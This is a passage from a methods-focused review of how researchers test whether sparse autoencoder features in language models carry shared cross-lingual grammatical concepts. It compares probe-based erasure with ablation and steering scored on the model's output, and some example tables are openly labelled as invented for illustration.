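In the abstract of the published paper, Brinkmann and colleagues write that the deletion lowers "classifier performance". The paper's project page, *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), instead describes a loss in "the model's ability to correctly predict grammatical properties", with agreement between subject and verb as its example, and puts what remains at little better than guessing in every tested language. The page lists the paper's four authors, Brinkmann, Wendler, Bartelt and Mueller, at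 the top and has no separate credit for the text, so readers will naturally take the wording as theirs.

This wording overstates the result, because the experiment did not measure agreement. To measure it, the researchers would have had to pass the edited activations through layers 17 to 32 and check whether the model began to prefer "the dogs barks". Their translation experiment does use those layers, but it fixes one feature at a chosen value instead of deleting the shared set. The abstract on the same project page describes the result accurately, as a decline in classifier performance.

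Brinkmann and colleagues take a milder form of the same step in the paper, where they infer from the probes' results that language models themselves rely on shared representations to detect grammatical concepts. They are more careful in their limitations section, describing the probes as measuring whether a linear boundary can separate the concept in the model's activations. The model may well lose its grammatical ability without these features, but this deletion supports only the claim that languages share them, not the project page's claim that the model uses them.

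### Older methods of removing a concept

Before researchers used SAEs to study grammar, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested in *Amnesic Probing* whether BERT uses the information that a probe can detect. They erased information about parts of speech from its activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured the change in the predictions. They found that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that the model used that property to predict words.

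Erasing a concept takes more than defeating one probe. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, starts by training a linear probe with weights w. It then removes from each activation the part that lies along w:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

For the earlier toy activation x = (5.1, 4.9) and probe w = (2, −1), w · x is 5.3 and w · w is 5. Subtracting 1.06w gives x′ = (2.98, 5.96), for which w · x′ = 0. Ablation makes this dot product 0 for every other activation too, so the probe now gives the same answer to every input. The formula guarantees this result, so it doesn't count as success in INLP. That method trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing.

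Deleting an SAE feature is a weaker operation. In the toy case, deleting the first feature left (3.1, 4.9), which still has a value of 3.1 along that feature's direction. The overlapping feature v₃ contributes 3 of this, and the reconstruction error contributes 0.1. A new probe can still use any information about the concept that remains there.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the concept. No linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the formula, though a nonlinear classifier might.

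Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, objected to methods that take their directions from probes. They made conditions as favourable as possible for a probe to use only the concept, but the trained probe still gave some weight to other properties. Removing the probe's direction therefore also removes part of those properties, and losing them may explain any change in the model's behaviour. The objection also applies to SAE features, because the probe's weights determine how the features rank. The comma feature from the earlier example could be selected for deletion this way.

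### Measuring completeness and side effects

Erasure can fail by leaving some of the concept in place or by damaging something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both for several methods. They call a method complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure.)

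The experiments used BERT and more than a million English sentences from Wikipedia. The task was to choose the correct verb form, such as "locks" over "lock" in "The boy with the keys … the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". The other property was the grammatical number of a noun that comes just before the verb but isn't the subject, here "keys".

To avoid circularity, they trained one group of probes on 40% of the sentences to carry out the interventions, trained a second group on another 40% to measure the effects, and tested on the remaining 20%. They also removed the correlation between the two nouns' numbers from the second group's data, since a probe could otherwise learn to predict one noun's number from the other's. On unaltered activations, the second group was right 99.4% of the time for the subject's number and 88.4% for the other noun's.

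The table shows results for BERT's last layer, with each method at the setting that best balanced the two measures, which both run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases number | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | erases number | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | switches singular and plural | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | switches singular and plural | 0.89 | 0.40 |
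| AutoAttack | switches singular and plural | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| PGD | switches singular and plural | 0.73 | 0.39 |

RLACE looks for the smallest set of directions whose removal makes a linear classifier fail. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries. The last three methods train a small neural network as a probe and adjust the activation until the probe's prediction flips.

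INLP's score shows how much difference an independent probe can make. For a property with two values, Canby and colleagues count erasure as complete when the probe used for scoring gives each value a probability of 50%. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the probe still gave one value a probability of about 83% on average. Scoring with the classifiers that INLP used for the removal would have shown complete erasure, because after the projection they give every activation the same output.

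An erasure may also score low because the resulting representation is unlike anything in the probe's training data. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence corresponds to "boy" with its number removed, whereas switching from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys". They think this explains why AlterRep did much better than INLP with the same classifiers.

The same difficulty can arise with SAE features. If the researcher sets the plural features of "dogs" to zero and leaves the singular features at zero, the activation may represent neither number, even though zero is a normal value for a plural feature, which is inactive in many sentences. The researcher can avoid this by giving all of these features the values they have in the matching sentence with "dog". The intervention then switches the number from plural to singular instead of erasing it.

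Canby and colleagues also weaken the older criticisms. Earlier critics tested only linear erasure, and they asked whether a model could learn to use the concept again with further training, rather than whether the original model uses it. In the newer experiments, more complete interventions generally changed more of BERT's verb choices, so it is worth checking how complete an intervention was before drawing conclusions from its apparent lack of effect.

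### Repairing the probe-scored test

Several controls would make deleting SAE features more informative. A probe given the SAE's reconstruction with some features missing also loses the reconstruction error, the part of the original activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting the features from the original activation instead, which keeps the error in place. They also recommend the simplest control, a null edit, which runs the whole procedure without changing any feature. Any drop in accuracy after a null edit comes from the procedure itself.

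The researcher should also delete random sets of the same size, made up of features that fire about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. Every feature's direction has length one, so deleting features with the same activations removes vectors of the same length. This control matters most for large sets, because removing hundreds of strong features could disturb any probe. If deleting the chosen set does more damage than deleting any of 99 random sets, the result is significant at the 1% level.

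But random features are easy to beat. If feature directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, their cosine similarity with the probe's weights would typically be about 1/64, so a random feature would have about 1/64 of the effect of an equally strong feature aligned with those weights. Almost any set chosen using the probe will do better. Features that rank high for an unrelated value, such as past tense, are a harder comparison for the plural because they are also strong and often shared across languages.

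Choosing the features on one half of the sentences and testing them on the other half prevents a feature from getting into the set because of a few unusual sentences, but it doesn't remove the circularity if the same probe scores both halves. The probe's weights stay the same, so deleting a feature changes the logit by the same amount per unit of activation in both halves. The second half needs its own probe, like the judging probes of Canby and colleagues. Even then, both probes may use the same shortcut, such as sentence length.

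Training a new probe after the deletion tests whether the information is still present. If the new probe matches the old one's original accuracy, the old probe relied on the deleted features, but other features or the reconstruction error carry enough information to replace them. If its accuracy stays low, the deleted features accounted for nearly all the information about number that a linear probe can use. The researcher must test the new probe on sentences that weren't in its training data.

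A nonlinear probe is also worth training. In BERT, Canby and colleagues found that methods based on small neural networks were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. They suggest that the model may represent number less linearly in its early and middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues used linear probes and features that are directions, both in the middle of their models.

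The control that most directly tests the cross-lingual claim uses a language that wasn't used to select the features. With 15 languages that have grammatical gender, the researcher can select the shared features from 14, delete them, and test the probe for the remaining language, then repeat this for each language in turn. A drop in the probe's performance then can't result from choosing features for their effect on that probe. Leaving out a whole language family at a time is better still.

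Probes for other concepts should still work after the ablation. If deleting the plural features also makes the tense probe fail, the features are not specific to number, or the deletion has damaged the activation as a whole. Some side effects are reasonable. For example, deleting the singular features will probably harm a gender probe, because many singular features are also masculine features.

The results below are invented to show how these controls work together. Half of the Turkish sentences have the value under test, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

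| Probe | Deleted features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish plural | none | 90% |
| Turkish plural | random, matched in number and strength | 86% |
| Turkish plural | shared plural features, chosen with Turkish included | 60% |
| Turkish plural | shared plural features, chosen without Turkish | 71% |
| Turkish plural, retrained after deletion | shared plural features, chosen without Turkish | 87% |
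| Turkish past tense | none | 88% |
| Turkish past tense | shared plural features, chosen without Turkish | 85% |

The 60% alone would look like the published result. The 71% is better evidence because the researcher chose those features without any Turkish data, and accuracy is still 15 points lower than with random features. Some features that matter for number in other languages therefore also matter to the Turkish probe, and the small change in the tense probe suggests that they are fairly specific. But the retrained probe reaches 87%, so most of the information about Turkish plurals is still available elsewhere in the activation. The researcher could conclude from these figures that Turkish shares some plural features with the other languages, but not that the model represents the Turkish plural mainly through them.

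## Ablation and steering scored by the model's output

A use claim is about what the model writes. In an output-scored test of such a claim, a researcher changes a feature, runs the remaining layers on the altered activation, and measures how the model's predictions change. The test needs no probe, so it can expose a feature like Q, which fires on "many" and "much" and reached the top of the ranking only because a probe relied on it.

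### The protocol

The researcher takes a minimal pair, such as "The boys in the garden" and "The boy in the garden", and stops each sentence just before the verb. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the researcher compares two of them:

m = ln p(correct form) − ln p(incorrect form)

If the model gives "play" a probability of 20% after "The boys in the garden" and "plays" 1%, m is ln 20, or about 3. An m of zero means the two forms are equally likely, and m is negative when the incorrect form is more likely.

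When a verb form consists of several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of those tokens' log-probabilities. If one form is the beginning of another, the shorter form's probability can include part of the longer form's. For example, one of the Turkish pairs that Brinkmann and colleagues use is *değil* ("is not") and *değiller* ("are not"), and a model may produce *değil* as the first token of *değiller*. Scoring each form together with the space or full stop that follows it solves this.

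The edit should change the chosen features and nothing else. Lamsiyah and colleagues write it as

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the model's activation (x in the earlier formulas), and D is a matrix whose columns are the features' directions. The lists z and z′ hold the features' strengths before and after the edit. The edit doesn't change the reconstruction error.

Feeding the model an edited reconstruction instead would also discard the reconstruction error, which can badly damage the model's performance. Tumurchuluun and colleagues inserted reconstructions from LLaMA Scope, a published set of SAEs, at two layers of Llama-3.1-8B without changing any feature. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the past tense fell from 81% to 13%. If they had also deleted a tense feature, they could have mistaken this damage for the feature's effect. When they used reconstructions from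 an SAE they had trained themselves, which had a lower error, accuracy stayed at 81%.

The edit should normally cover every token before the verb. By the middle of the network, attention may already have copied the plural number of "boys" to the residual stream at "garden", where the model predicts the verb, so an edit at "boys" alone could come too late.

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary. In the plural sentence, the researcher sets the plural feature P to zero, or to its value in the singular sentence, and checks whether m falls. Steering tests whether the feature is sufficient. In the singular sentence, the researcher raises P to its value in the plural sentence and checks whether the model moves towards "play". Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that "necessary" and "sufficient" apply only to the interventions and contexts tested, because another pathway may replace a deleted feature,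 and a raised feature may act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The researcher then repeats both tests in every language the claim covers, using the same score. It helps to report the change in m as well as how often the preference reverses. If m starts at 5 in English and 1 in Arabic, a drop of 2 reverses the preference only in Arabic, although the effect is equally large in both.

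### One sentence in English and Arabic

In Arabic, "The boys in the garden play" is *al-awlād fī al-ḥadīqa yalʿabūn*, and "The boy in the garden plays" is *al-walad fī al-ḥadīqa yalʿab*. An Arabic verb must agree in number with a human subject that comes before it, so a competent model should assign a clearly higher probability to the form that agrees. The probabilities below are invented.

| Subject | Feature P | Plural verb | Singular verb | m |
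|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | unchanged | 20% | 1% | 3.0 |
| boys | set to zero | 12% | 6% | 0.7 |
| boy | unchanged | 1% | 20% | 3.0 |
| boy | raised | 8% | 10% | 0.2 |
| *awlād* ("boys") | unchanged | 10% | 1% | 2.3 |
| *awlād* | set to zero | 8% | 1% | 2.1 |
| *walad* ("boy") | unchanged | 1% | 15% | 2.7 |
| *walad* | raised | 9% | 6% | −0.4 |

In English, both edits greatly weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. In Arabic, raising P makes the model prefer the wrong verb, but deleting P has almost no effect. The later layers can evidently respond to P in Arabic, but the model has enough other evidence that *awlād* is plural to prefer the correct verb without P.

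The same result across hundreds of sentences would support the use claim for English. For Arabic, it would show only that P can influence agreement, not that agreement depends on it. It would also count against invariance, because deleting P lowers m by 2.3 in English but only 0.2 in Arabic. A researcher who had only steered the model would have reported success in both languages.

### Test items from treebanks

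MultiBLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs in 101 languages, shows how to produce such sentences in bulk from Universal Dependencies and UniMorph. A program searches a treebank for a verb with a plural subject, as in "The girls thank her". It then looks up the form that differs only in number, "thanks", and swaps it in. The words before the verb become the prompt, and m is computed from the two verb forms.

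Mismatches between the two resources also affect this method. They are much more common for Turkish and Irish than for Spanish, so some languages will have many more usable items than others.

Other sentences are unusable for grammatical reasons. English "thanked" is the same in the singular and the plural, so most English items will be in the present tense. If the verb comes before its subject, as it often does in Arabic, a model that processes text in order has no subject yet for the verb to agree with. The researcher also has to remove items that the unaltered model gets wrong, and should report how many remain in each language.

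Ablation to zero needs only these pairs, which change the verb but not the subject. Steering also needs a matching sentence with a singular subject to supply a natural value for P. In English the program can replace "girls" with "girl", but in Spanish it also has to change the article and any adjectives (*las niñas altas*, "the tall girls", becomes *la niña alta*, "the tall girl").

### Steering translations

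Brinkmann and colleagues steered a model while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They tested number, tense and gender, except gender in Turkish. For each concept, they inspected the multilingual features and picked the one whose activations were easiest to interpret. They built the sentences from templates and kept only those for which Llama-3-8B assigned a higher probability to the grammatical continuation.

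The prompt contained two example translations followed by the sentence to translate. Each time the model produced a token, the researchers set the chosen feature to a multiple of its highest activation in 20 million tokens of web text. They edited only the last token's activation and kept the reconstruction error. Each setting had 64 examples.

To score the result, they generated one translation with steering and one without, fed both texts back into the unaltered model, and applied their original probes. Efficacy is the share of examples in which the target concept's probe changed its label, and selectivity is the share in which no other concept's probe did. They report both measures in charts, and write in the text that a single feature is often sufficient, though for some concepts it often isn't, and that steering very rarely affects other concepts.

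Scoring ablation and steering by the model's output gives much better evidence than deleting features and reading the same layer with a probe. The edit has to pass through the rest of the network and change the words the model writes. The probe then receives only those words, in a new run without any edit. A feature that affects only the probe's logit would fail this test.

The test still isn't independent of the probes, because the same probes rank the features and score the translations. If the plural probe relies partly on sentence length, a feature that makes sentences longer could rank high for that reason and then succeed by producing longer translations. Selectivity can also be misleading, because a tense probe that labels almost every sentence "present" will rarely change its label, which makes any intervention look selective. The sentences follow templates, so counting *est* and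 *sont* ("is" and "are") in the French output would have been a simple check.

Steering at every step also affects the subject. If a German sentence about one actor becomes *Les acteurs sont* in French, the feature has made the translation plural, but the verb still agrees with its subject. To test whether the model uses the feature for agreement, the researcher would have to hold the translated subject constant and measure only the verb.

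The gender sentences are about people with typical male or female names. "When Sam was at the park" leads to "he", and "When Sarah was at the park" leads to "she". The French and German sentences work the same way. A feature that represents whether a person is male or female would pass this test, even if it never fired on a feminine noun like *la table*. The experiment therefore can't establish that the feature represents grammatical gender.

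Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the activation multiple for each concept and language, and they don't mention using separate examples to do this. If they tuned and tested on the same 64 sentences, the success rates are too high. Even with separate examples, a rate of 50% on 64 sentences has a margin of error of about 12 points. Tuning also hides differences between languages, because a feature that needs three times its maximum activation in French and ten times in Turkish would count as working in both.

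They then tried the same interventions on ordinary sentences from Flores-101, a collection of texts translated into 101 languages. They show several translations in which the tense, number or gender changed as intended, but they also report failures and some nonsensical output.

### Steering tense in English and German

Tumurchuluun and colleagues scored the model's answers directly. A typical question is "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", with the options "barks", "barked" and "will bark", and the model answers with a letter. They multiplied the activations of their English tense features at layer 15, layer 16 or both. The table shows accuracy with a factor of 5 at the layers that worked best in English for each set of features.

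| Questions | No steering | Past features | Present features | Future features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English past | 81% | 84% | 72% | 83% |
| English present | 39% | 36% | 50% | 38% |
| English future | 76% | 85% | 81% | 87% |
| German past | 63% | 68% | 53% | 66% |
| German present | 60% | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| German future | 44% | 42% | 38% | 44% |

The reported gains of "up to 11%" are percentage points, as in the rise from 39% to 50% for the English present. Guessing gives 33%, so the unsteered model did little better than chance on those questions.

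The past features raised accuracy on English future questions by 9 points and on past questions by only 3. If they pushed the model towards the past tense, accuracy on future questions should have fallen, because "barked" is wrong after "tomorrow". Overlap between the sets may be part of the reason, since all 6 past features and all 11 present features are also among the 24 future features. Some of these features may help the model interpret time expressions or answer multiple-choice questions in general.

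The cloze questions that Tumurchuluun and colleagues describe all contain a time expression, so this experiment can't support their conclusion that the effect persists without words like "yesterday".

Transfer to German was partial. The present features raised accuracy on German present questions by 12 points, about as much as in English, although the SAE's training text included no German. The past features raised accuracy on German past and present questions by 5 points each, which is weak evidence for a past-tense feature. Accuracy on German future questions never rose noticeably. Besides differing from English in word order, German often uses the present tense for future events, as in *Morgen bellt der Hund* ("the dog will bark tomorrow"), so some answers counted as errors may have been acceptable.

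Setting the features to zero lowered English accuracy on their own tense by at most 3 points. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suggest that other features compensate. The experiment is therefore some evidence that these features can influence the choice of verb, but almost none that the model depends on them.

### A language model as judge

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied 99 linguistic phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, using Llama-3.1-8B. For each phenomenon, they created 50 sentences that contain it and 50 slightly edited versions that don't. They then looked for features that fire on the original sentences but not on the edited versions.

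A feature's "probability of sufficiency" is how often adding the phenomenon to a sentence turns on the feature when it was off, and its "probability of necessity" is how often removing the phenomenon turns the feature off. Both scores describe when a feature fires, so they support a detection claim. They differ from the sufficiency and necessity tested by steering and ablation. The scores also depend on how the phenomenon is removed. One example for the plural changes "I like these books" to "I like these book", which is ungrammatical. A feature that separates the two sentences may respond to correct agreement between "these" and its noun rather than to the plural.

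To test the effect on output, Jing and colleagues set a feature to 10 or to 0 and had the model generate text. Human evaluators could not easily distinguish the effects because they were so small, so the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the linguistic phenomenon had become more or less prominent. They did the same with random features as a control.

| Phenomenon | Raised to 10 | Random features raised | Set to zero | Random features set to zero |
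|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are success rates. Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features they tested have clear causal effects, but the figures for past tense don't support this. If each rate comes from 50 trials, raising the past-tense features succeeded 6 times, and raising random features succeeded twice. Setting the past-tense features to zero succeeded 24 times, compared with 22 for random features. Chance could easily explain both differences.

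When Jing and colleagues set random features to zero, the judge also found less past tense in 44% of the trials. They think the interventions may lower the quality of the text and so affect the judge's answers. When they changed more features at once, the success rate for removing a phenomenon rose and the rate for adding one fell, even with random features. For past tense, counting the past and present verbs in the output would avoid much of this problem.

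The paper doesn't report the output results separately for English and Chinese, so the experiment can't support a claim that the model uses the same features in both languages. The paper compares the two languages by measuring how many features they share for 24 matched sets of phenomena, only two of which concern word forms. The overlap was lower for word forms and syntax than for meaning and language use.

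### Features that recur across translation settings

Nguyen and colleagues studied far more language settings, but not a grammatical concept. They looked for features that make a model start translating a text instead of, say, commenting on it. Earlier work had found such features in Gemma 2 using only English instructions and English source texts.

They searched in four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either Chinese or English. They measured activations on 98 examples at three kinds of position, such as the token just before the source text. At each position, they kept up to 50 features that fired more than 60% of the time with a mean activation above 10.

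A second filter tested whether each feature has a consistent effect inside the model by setting the feature to zero in many prompts and recording how the model's state at the last token changed. A feature passed if a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in those changes. Between 42 and 83 features per setting passed in Gemma 2, and between 45 and 206 in Gemma 3. The number that passed in all four settings was, coincidentally, 22 in both models.

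They then doubled each feature or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, using 862 new examples. The table shows the range of changes in COMET, the translation score, across the four settings for the successful feature in each model and for two features that failed.

| Feature | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, feature 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, feature 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 |
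| Gemma 3, layer 20, feature 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, feature 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 |

Ablation alone isn't enough to identify a translation feature. Deleting feature 273 harmed translations more than deleting any other feature in Gemma 3, so by that test it would have looked like the most important translation feature. But doubling it also made translations worse, which suggests that the model needs it near its normal value for some other reason.

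The search might also have discarded a good feature by requiring it to pass in all four settings. To check, Nguyen and colleagues doubled 20 Gemma 2 features that had passed for English to Chinese but not in all four. The best raised COMET by 0.65 points, compared with 4.61 for feature 5717 in the same setting.

They then tested the successful feature from each model in 23 settings, including the original four. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature raised COMET by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and zeroing it lowered the score in every setting. In Gemma 3, doubling it significantly improved the score in 19 settings, and zeroing it significantly lowered the score in 22. The gains were smaller in Gemma 3, perhaps because that model already translates better.

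When Gemma 2 had to translate from English to Chinese, a language-identification program did not recognise 35.6% of the model's outputs as Chinese. Doubling the feature lowered this share to 21.9%, and setting it to zero raised the share to 52.9%. This fits the idea that the feature starts a translation, and it means that the change in COMET partly reflects whether the model translated at all.

Doubling the Gemma 2 feature had little effect on how well the model summarised texts or found names in them, so it doesn't seem to improve multilingual output in general. The summarisation result is weaker evidence because the model's scores were already close to zero in three of the four languages.

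Appearing on many languages' lists is not enough to show that a feature encodes a cross-lingual grammatical concept. In each model, 21 of 22 recurring features failed, although they had passed stricter filters than a place in the top 32. Feature 22860 would have to pass both ablation and steering tests in each of the 15 languages with gender labels. Nguyen and colleagues' design is also worth copying. They searched in a few languages, then tested the result in others with the same factor of 2 in every language, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues tuned the strength by language.

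The failure rate may not carry over to grammatical concepts. Starting a translation is a single decision at a predictable place in the prompt, so one feature could control it. Grammatical number affects nouns, verbs, adjectives and pronouns throughout a text, and the model may spread it over several features that each have a small effect. Testing them one at a time could miss all of them. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their 21 failed features might still contribute jointly. The two studies also selected features differently. Nguyen and colleagues required features to be active at certain positions and change the model's internal state in a consistent direction, while Brinkmann and colleagues required them to affect a probe for a particular concept.

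Doubling doesn't suit every grammatical test either. If the plural feature P is at zero in "The boy in the garden", doubling it leaves it at zero, so the researcher has to insert a value from the plural sentence instead.

### Side effects to rule out

An intervention can change the language of the output without changing m. Suppose the probabilities of "play" and "plays" fall from 20% and 1% to 0.2% and 0.01% because the model is about to switch to French. Their ratio is the same, so m is still 3.0, although the model will hardly ever write either word. Reporting the combined probability of the two forms shows this drop.

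A language identifier can do the same for generated text, but it may be unreliable for short outputs in closely related languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* therefore also counts letters that occur in only one of the two languages, such as Norwegian *æ* and *ø* or Swedish *ä* and *ö*.

Strong steering can also make the text incoherent. Brinkmann and colleagues report that extreme activations often make a model repeat the same token indefinitely. A probe might well label an endless series of "dogs" as plural, which would then be scored as a success. Researchers should count such outputs as failures and report how common they are in each language. Steering random features by the same amount would show how much of the incoherence comes from the size of the edit alone.

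Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Jing and colleagues raised each feature to 10, regardless of layer. Their past-tense feature is in layer 8, where the English features for word forms had an average maximum activation of only 0.35. If both numbers are on the same scale, 10 is almost 30 times that maximum. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the strength of their translation features, the benefit usually peaked at two or three times the normal activation, then levelled off or reversed.

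If steering changes the output only when a feature is set far above its normal range, this shows that the feature's direction can affect the output, but not that its ordinary activations do. The normal range may also differ between languages. If a plural feature typically reaches 8 on English plurals and 2 on Arabic ones, setting it to 8 in both languages gives an ordinary value in English but four times the usual value in Arabic. Using values measured on matching sentences in each language avoids this problem.

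## Why probe effects and output effects come apart

Suppose a researcher deletes one feature, P, from the model's activations on sentences such as "The boys in the garden" and measures two things. The first is the accuracy of a plural probe at the same layer, trained separately from the probe used to select P. The second is m, the model's preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one, here "play" over "plays". Either measurement can change or stay the same, and each of the four combinations has several possible explanations.

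| Probe accuracy | Output | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes | changes | The model uses P for agreement; the edit acts through a route the model doesn't normally use; the edit does general damage | Compare the later components that the edit changes with those that a real change of number changes |
| changes | same | The model doesn't use P; it uses P for something other than verbs; something else replaces P; the probe relies on a property that goes along with number | Score other outputs, such as pronouns; raise P; delete P together with other plural features |
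| same | changes | P promotes certain verb forms directly; P helps the model find the subject; the probe misses what P carries | Vary the number of the noun nearest the verb; train a probe on single words |
| same | same | P is irrelevant; other features carry the same information; later layers compensate | Delete related features together; delete P by degrees |

### Only the probe changes

Brinkmann and colleagues report anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on the probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated. They don't say how many or which ones. They hypothesize that representing a concept differs from producing it, a distinction earlier work calls "knowing vs. saying".

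That explanation may be right, but there are simpler ones. The ranking doesn't account for the layers after the probe, and a feature such as Q, which fires on "many" and "much", can rank high without representing grammatical number.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found clearer cases of features that detect a grammatical property but have no visible effect on the model's output. They trained two-layer models on artificial languages, so they knew the grammar exactly. In the model trained on a small fragment of English, they found an SAE feature that fires only on adjectives. They held this feature at different fixed values, from the negative of its maximum to its maximum, while the model wrote sentences. The mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed.

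Another of their languages consists of arithmetic expressions. One feature fires when the sequence needs exactly one more expression to be complete. If the model relied on this feature, fixing it at a high or low value should make the model stop too early or too late. In the examples they report, the model wrote the correct number of expressions at every setting. A feature can therefore match a grammatical property closely without controlling it. The model may still make some use of this feature, since other features may also carry the count.

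A researcher should next measure P's effect on words other than the verb. If deleting P makes "himself" more likely than "themselves" after "The boys hurt", the model uses P for pronouns, and the claim about what the model uses P for needs to name pronouns instead of verbs. Raising P in singular sentences is also informative, because a backup source of plural information can hide the effect of deleting P more easily than the effect of adding it.

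### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a more general reason why probe and output effects differ. It distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to particular tokens, from output features, which mainly promote particular tokens, and scores each feature on both roles.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens with the highest logits under the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final output step directly to the feature's direction.

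To compute the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and take the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add a large amount to the feature, ten times the strongest activation of any feature there. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

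(1 − the token's rank / the size of the vocabulary) × the token's probability

The output score is this value minus the same value without the edit. A token ranked 1,000th out of 250,000 still gets a factor of 0.996, so in practice the score is roughly how much the edit raises one token's probability.

They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In between, both are low. Features rarely score high on both.

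One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Raising it far enough made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and raising it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

One of the exceptions is a grammatical feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, which has an input score of 0.91 and an output score of 0.13. Its list contains "have" and "has", as well as Dutch *hebben*, Italian *hanno* and Greek *έχουν*. Raising the feature's activation made the model write "I believe the answer been found so far", which again continues as though the feature's own word, here "has", had just appeared.

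Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores, steered with the rest, and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in the generated text. With the strictest filter, the average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing random features made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they considered only later layers. Some of this gain comes from using the same list of tokens for both the output score and the success measure.

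AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent measure. It combines scores for how well a text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction.

| SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

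The filter improves scores by less than the two- to threefold that Arad and colleagues describe. Compared with their own unfiltered runs, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The gain over AxBench's published figures is larger, at 2.9-fold and 3.4-fold, because their unfiltered runs already scored higher than AxBench's.

### Grammar features from a middle layer

Brinkmann and colleagues took their features from layer 16 of 32, close to the depth where Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds in Gemma-2. If Llama-3-8B follows a similar pattern, many of its grammar features may have little direct effect on the next word, which would fit Brinkmann and colleagues' anecdotal remark.

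A low output score is weak evidence against a grammar feature. A plural feature might make thousands of plural words slightly more likely without giving any one of them a high probability. The prompt "In my experience," also doesn't call for a verb that agrees with anything. The input score is biased in the same way, because a feature that fires on all kinds of plural nouns will fire on far more than 20 different tokens. An abstract grammar feature could therefore score low on both measures in any layer. Researchers should test such a feature with m, or the combined probability of many plural forms compared with their singular counterparts.

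A middle-layer feature can also act through attention. Liu and Deng (2026) studied this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* by combining each feature's direction with the weights of the next attention layer. These weights determine which earlier tokens each token attends to and how much attention it receives from later ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise particular input tokens are common in early layers and almost absent after the first third. Features that promote particular output tokens become common towards the end. Features are most involved in attention in the middle layers.

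Liu and Deng tested their predictions by deleting features. When their method linked a feature to where a token attends, deleting it changed that token's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as deleting a comparable feature at the same position. For features linked to attracting attention, the ratios were 9 to 37. These tests measured attention rather than grammar, so they don't show whether plural features work this way.

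If P does, it may help the token just before the verb, "garden", attend to "boys". Deleting P would then reduce the attention from "garden" to "boys" in layer 17, which a researcher can measure directly. The deletion might not change the model's prediction for the word right after "boys" but still affect its prediction for the verb several words later.

### Only the output changes

A feature can also affect agreement without carrying any information about number. Suppose a feature S marks the subject of a sentence in the same way whether the subject is singular or plural. Deleting S could make the model match the verb to a nearer noun, while the plural probe at that layer works as well as before.

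Sentences with two nouns can reveal this. The figures below are invented.

| Sentence | Correct verb | Drop in m after deleting S |
|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | play | 2.1 |
| The boys near the cars | play | 0.1 |
| The boy near the cars | plays | 1.9 |
| The boy near the car | plays | 0.1 |

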